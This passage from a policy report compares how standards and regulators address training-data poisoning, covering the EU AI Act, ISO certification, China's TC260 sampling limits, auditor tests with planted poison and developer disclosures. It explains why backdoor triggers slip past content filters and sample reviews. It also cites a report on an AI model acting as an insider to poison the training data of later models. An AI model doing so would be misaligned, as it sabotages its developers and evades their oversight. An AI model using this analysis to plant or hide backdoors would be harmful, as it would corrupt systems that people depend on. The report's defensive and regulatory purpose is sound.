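- setting and meeting requirements for data quality
- recording provenance
- preparing data for use

All of these controls can help against poisoning. The control on provenance, for instance, requires a documented process for recording where data came from throughout its life. But the organisation designs the process, so two certified companies may keep records of very different quality. An organisation can also exclude a control if it explains why the control isn't needed.

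A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. Dhiman points out that it covers the organisation's processes and not any particular AI system, so it can't replace the legal assessment that the Act requires. The Act doesn't require an ISO certificate, as a member of the committee drafting the European standards stresses in *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian-language opinion piece in Digi.no. The committee member adds that the new standards are meant to make compliance clearer, not easier.

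### China's numerical limits

China has gone further in setting numbers. In February 2024 TC260, the committee responsible for the country's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Before collecting data from a source, a developer has to assess it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer checks again after collection, with the same 5% limit. It then tests the corpus as a whole:

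| Test | Minimum sample | Minimum share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 4,000 items | 96% |
| Keywords, classifiers and similar tools | 10% of the corpus | 98% |

Annotators are also not allowed to review their own labels, and a reviewer has to approve every label that concerns safety. This hinders a dishonest annotator, who would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

The committee's document was the forerunner of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 along with standards on training data and annotation. National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but in practice companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register their services and submit a security assessment. The requirements set out what that assessment should contain.

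Two assessors who apply these limits to the same sample should reach similar results, which cannot be expected when they interpret a phrase like "where appropriate". But the limits apply to prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, so a harmless-looking document containing a backdoor trigger would pass.

The samples are also too small to find rare poison. If m of N documents are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

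$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n$$

If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, as in the worked example on filters, a sample of 4,000 has a 0.6% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 1.9 million documents. This would take about 31,000 hours at a minute each, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned document. The automated test covers 10% of the corpus and would include about 25 of the 250, but its keywords and classifiers are built to find illegal text and are unlikely to flag them.

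### What an auditor can and can't check

An auditor can check a good deal about how a company handles its data:

- recompute the hash of the training set and compare it with the signed one
- read the access logs to see who could add or relabel examples
- pick training examples at random and ask the company to show where each came from
- confirm that screening took place before training, and run the filter again on a sample

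These checks can reveal missing records, weak access controls and datasets that someone altered after signing, but they can't show that the data is free of poison. The limits of detection described earlier also apply to auditors, who usually have less time and access than developers. As with suppliers' dataset certificates, an honest auditor can only report that certain tests found nothing.

Auditors can also test a filter by planting poisoned examples in a copy of the data. If they plant 300 and the filter catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of examples of that kind, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result doesn't extend to other kinds of poison, so the auditor should choose the examples, not the company being audited.

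Under the AI Act, most providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The Omnibus lists the types of system that outside assessors can seek approval to assess, and biometrics is the only Annex III category on the list. The bank would therefore decide for itself whether its measures against poisoning were appropriate, and a regulator might examine that decision only after something had gone wrong.

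### Surveys of practice

The evidence on how many organisations defend against poisoning is thin and fairly old. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Data poisoning worried them more than any other attack, but 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

Part of the reason may be that practitioners don't think of these attacks as a separate problem. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. Someone who confuses the two may believe that password-protecting a database is enough to prevent poisoning.

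A larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), surveyed 139 practitioners. Organisations had more defences in place if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. Deciding on defences this way is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it works badly against backdoors, because an organisation can have one for years without knowing it was attacked.

Low rates of defence against data poisoning don't prove that organisations are negligent. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information that attackers rarely get in practice. A factory that trains a fault detector on its own sensor readings may have good reason to spend its money elsewhere.

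These samples are small, and people who agree to discuss AI security probably know more about it than most. The interviews with 28 organisations also predate all but the earliest work on the frameworks compared here, so they can't show whether the guidance has changed what organisations do. They indicate where organisations started, but they can't be used to estimate percentages for 2026.

### What leading developers disclose

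The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the risks they test for and the safeguards they will apply. The 2025 editions concentrate on dangerous capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar but longer list. Poisoning is an attack on a model, so it doesn't fit this scheme. The security sections of such frameworks deal mainly with preventing theft of model parameters, but many of the same access controls would also make it harder for an intruder to alter stored data.

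System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain a little more about data. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) states that Anthropic cleaned its training data with methods that included deduplication and classification. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes filtering for quality, personal information and harmful content. Both companies may well screen for poison too, but neither card gives a detection rate or explains how the company would measure one, so an outside reader can't tell whether 250 poisoned documents would get through.

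Developers do publish research on data poisoning. Anthropic staff worked on the experiments by Souly and colleagues that established the 250-document figure. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) discusses whether the model itself could act as an insider and poison the training data of later models. This risk grows as developers use models to write and filter training data.

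Developers have a reason to keep some details of their filters private, because publishing them would help attackers avoid the filters. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, accept that developers can leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see the details. They also want developers to track the risk of poisoning even where nobody can measure it yet. A developer could do both by publishing the share of planted poison that its filter caught and showing only auditors how the filter works.

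### Flexible duties or testable ones?

The argument for flexible wording is that systems vary too much for a single rule. A hospital that trains on its own scans and a company that trains on the open web face different attackers, so the same rule would be too strict for one or too weak for the other. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on safety regulation, where operators must often reduce a risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", and proposes criteria for adjusting controls on data and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

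Flexible duties also stay useful for longer. A law written in 2020 might have required activation clustering, and every provider would have had to keep using it even after Qi and colleagues showed how to evade it. Fixed numerical limits, such as China's, carry another danger: companies will meet a target that has little to do with poisoning.

However, a duty that nobody can test is easy to meet on paper. Dhiman cites scholars who criticise the AI Act for relying more on correct procedure than on continuing assessment of the system. Two banks could both declare their measures appropriate even if one has tested its filter against planted poisoned data and the other has only written a policy. Customers couldn't tell them apart, and the first bank would have paid more for no commercial benefit. Vague duties can also be hard on honest companies, which learn what the regulator considers appropriate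 only when it investigates them.

A standard could combine the two approaches by requiring every provider of a system that learns from outside data to run a planted-poison test, without setting a pass mark. Regulators would get comparable results, which they don't have now, and could later use them to set a pass mark for the systems where a backdoor would do the most harm. The test would have to change regularly, or providers would tune their filters to it.
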